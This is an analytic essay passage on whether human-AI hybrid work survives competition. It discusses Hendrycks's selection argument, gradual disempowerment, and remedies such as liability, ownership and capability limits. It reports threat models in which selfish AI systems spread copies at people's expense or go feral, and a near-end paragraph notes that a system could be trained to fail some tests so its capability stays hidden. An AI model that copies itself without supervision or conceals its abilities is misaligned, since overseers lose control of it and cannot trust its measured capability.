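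Fading human skills can end a hybrid's lead even if the machine doesn't improve. The reviewer in the earlier example, who was right in 80% of the cases she flagged, helped until the machine's error rate fell below 0.28%. If lack of practice cuts her accuracy in those cases to 60%, she helps only while the machine's error rate is above about 0.74%. With a machine that errs in 0.5% of cases, she would therefore improve the results before her skills declined and worsen them afterwards.

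She could keep her skills by doing some cases without the machine, but that takes time, and a rival that skips the practice saves money as long as nothing goes wrong.

Some people will never learn the skill. If medical students expect machines to read scans in ten years, few will spend ten years learning to read them, even if radiologists with AI are still the best readers. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Hospitals that can't find trained radiologists then have to rely on machines, which helps bring about what the students expected.

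### Work arranged around machines

At the software company, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more changes in projects begun since 2022. In older projects they produced about 12% more, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the difference. Either way, the larger gain gives companies a reason to build software in the form that suits AI.

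Once a firm has reorganised, it can't easily bring people back. If it has cut its reviewers from 30 to 5 and now updates its product every hour, restoring human review would mean hiring 25 people and slowing its updates while its rivals carry on.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines that the reviewers check an AI's work carefully at first, but their employer removes them to save money after months or years without a correction. But a year without a serious error is weak evidence that they weren't needed. If such errors occur once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that a given year will pass without one.

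### The selection argument

Competition could remove people even if most managers wanted to keep them. Hendrycks bases his argument on three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. He applies them to AI systems, but they also fit firms that use AI:

1. Firms differ in how much they involve people (variation).
2. Firms keep the arrangements that worked, and rivals copy them (retention).
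3. Firms that involve people less grow faster (differential fitness).

If nobody can stop the competition, more and more of the work goes to firms with little human involvement. Suppose 99 careful firms each grow 5% a year and one careless firm of the same size grows 25% a year. After about 26 years, the careless firm is as large as the other 99 combined, even though no firm has changed its policy.

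The first two conditions are easy to accept. The third is doubtful during a hybrid period, because hybrids by definition do better work and customers may reward them for it. The condition still holds if the savings from making copies of machines and skipping approval outweigh the loss of quality, and that will differ between selling advertisements and designing bridges.

Hendrycks accepts that people may at first add useful variety to a group of AIs. But he expects machines to surpass people in possibly every mental ability, after which a mixed group would be like a jury of adults and toddlers. The comparison works best if every juror has an equal vote. A sensible group could give people's opinions almost no weight, so they would do little harm to its decisions, but the AIs would still have to wait for their input.

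The argument also assumes that coordination will be too weak to stop the competition. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the selection. Kulveit and colleagues expect coordination to be weak because AI companies profit from resisting regulation and can spend their profits on lobbying, while states want the economic and military benefits of AI for themselves. A country that forgoes those benefits to protect human influence may end up weaker than countries that don't.

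Both papers reach conclusions more serious than job loss. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads copies of themselves at people's expense. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, and that without this need people could gradually lose their influence over both, possibly for good.

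### Objections to the argument

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle by deciding which ones reproduce. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, and they can reject the ones that deceive or disobey. They can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow a rival's improvement, which makes the process less like natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous for AI systems to "go feral" and begin copying themselves without human supervision.

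*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, that developers select AI for usefulness and so make it submissive, even sycophantic.

These are good objections to the claim that AI will become selfish, but they give little reason to expect that people will stay in hybrids. A firm that breeds its machines for usefulness will want ones that need little supervision, and the more obedient a machine is, the safer it seems to leave unsupervised. Domestication could therefore remove people from the work as surely as natural selection would.

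Another objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have historically provoked political movements and conflict. Following the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

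This weakens the premise about coordination, since voters who fear for their jobs may demand limits that no firm would adopt alone. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that favour human influence but doubt that these would hold for long. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely and could change the outcome, but not that it would preserve hybrids, because angry voters might win generous pensions instead.

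*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only a few countries and companies would have to coordinate, and that they could respond as the problem developed, with help from AI. It adds that if AI reliably does what people want, the more likely result is that a small group of people holds most of the power. That would still be bad for most people, and the small group would not need to do its own thinking.

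### Comparative advantage

People might keep working with machines even if the machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce ten designs or do ten inspections, while a person can produce one design or do five inspections. An inspection takes the machine as long as a design, but takes the person only a fifth as long as a design. So if machine time is scarce, the person should inspect and the machine should design. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in inspections.

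An hour of the person's inspections saves half an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $60 an hour, an employer can pay her up to $30 an hour. If the price falls to $4, her work is worth at most $2 an hour, which is less than she needs to live on, so she loses her place as the horse did.

She can lose it sooner if working with her takes up machine time. If a machine has to spend more than half an hour explaining an hour's inspections to her and checking her results, it would be better off doing the inspections itself, even if she worked for free.

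Until then, comparative advantage makes people competitive without any law or agreement, because a rival that drops them loses cheap labour and gains nothing. But comparative advantage mostly supports separate jobs for people and machines, which connect them much more loosely than a hybrid mind would.

### Legal duties and liability

A law can require that a person make certain decisions. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, though it allows exceptions. Such a requirement protects hybrids from competition by ruling out the cheaper alternative, but it may not preserve the human contribution. If a bank clerk confirms every refusal in two seconds, the machine is effectively deciding alone.

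If one firm breaks the law, others have a reason to follow. Suppose a legally required human check costs $10 and a firm makes a million decisions a year. Skipping the checks saves $10 million, while a 10% chance of a $50 million fine costs only $5 million on average. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that a rule is much less effective if some countries don't adopt it.

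Making a firm liable for the harm its machines cause works differently, because it can make the hybrid truly competitive. The hybrid prevents harm that the firm could previously leave for others to bear. In Lijo's example, a human check pays for itself if the machine's error rate is above 0.85%. If the firm also has to compensate its customers, so that a missed error costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

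Liability law gives companies a reason to keep the person only until machines are safer without her. After that, insurers might charge more to cover a hybrid. Even before then, a rival in a country with weak liability law can drop the person and charge less, unless its customers' countries hold foreign sellers to the same standard as domestic ones.

### Customers who want people

Some customers want a human doctor to tell them bad news, or a ceramic bowl that a person has made. Hybrids can compete for these customers because the person is part of what they are paying for, and a purely artificial system can't supply that, however good it becomes. A rival that switches to machines wins the customers who care mainly about price, but not the rest.

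The protection fails if customers can't tell human work from machine work. A rival could sell machine-written poems under a human name, and honest poets would have to prove they wrote their own. Tastes can also change. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people already turn to AI for friendship and romance, partly because AI can offer unlimited patience and affection.

If most people lose their wages, fewer customers will be able to pay extra for human work. Those who can may want a person present without wanting her judgment. A patient, for example, may be happy with a kind doctor who reads out the machine's diagnosis.

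### Ownership

People could own the machines that replace them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest this money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could take more than half in taxes and give it to people.

This protects people's income but doesn't make hybrids competitive, and it may even speed up their decline. An owner who insists on approving every investment will probably earn less than one who lets an AI decide alone, and the same essay points out that people could compete by letting their AIs make money without any oversight. If one owner gives up control, the others have to do the same or accept a shrinking share of the wealth.

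The protection also depends on courts and governments that respect property. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them can't start again from wages, as a worker can. The essay itself also predicts that only a small fraction of people will own much capital.

### Agreed limits on machines

AI companies could agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, and raise the limits as safeguards improve. This would protect hybrids by holding back their rivals. It could also give researchers time to improve links to the brain, so that hybrids are more competitive when the limits rise.

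But a limit chosen for safety might still let machines be somewhat better than people. A machine at the limit could still work all night, run as a million copies and act without waiting for approval. To preserve hybrids, companies would have to set the limit low enough that people still had something to add, or restrict how firms use the machines. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limiting AI's autonomy in particular fields, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

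Whether a company gains by cheating depends on how soon the others notice. Suppose each company earns 3 a year if all keep to the limit and 1 if none does, while a company that cheats earns 5 a year until the others notice and abandon the agreement. If they notice after one year, the cheat has earned less in total by the end of the third year than if it had kept to the limit. If they take five years, a company that plans less than ten years ahead gains by cheating. If cheating gives a company a lead the others can't close, the threat of abandoning the agreement no longer deters it.

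So the agreement needs a reliable measure of what each system can do. If it relied on a single test, a company could hide a system's ability by training it to get some answers wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for optimism about such agreements because few companies and countries lead in AI, and they would deal with each other repeatedly.

A law that restricted purely artificial minds but not hybrids would still leave hybrids competing with each other. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* warns that people who merge with AI systems to keep up with them would face the same selection pressures as those systems. A person could get ahead of other hybrids by adding more machinery and leaving more decisions to it. To preserve the person's part in the thinking, the law would also have to limit how much of a hybrid could be machine.
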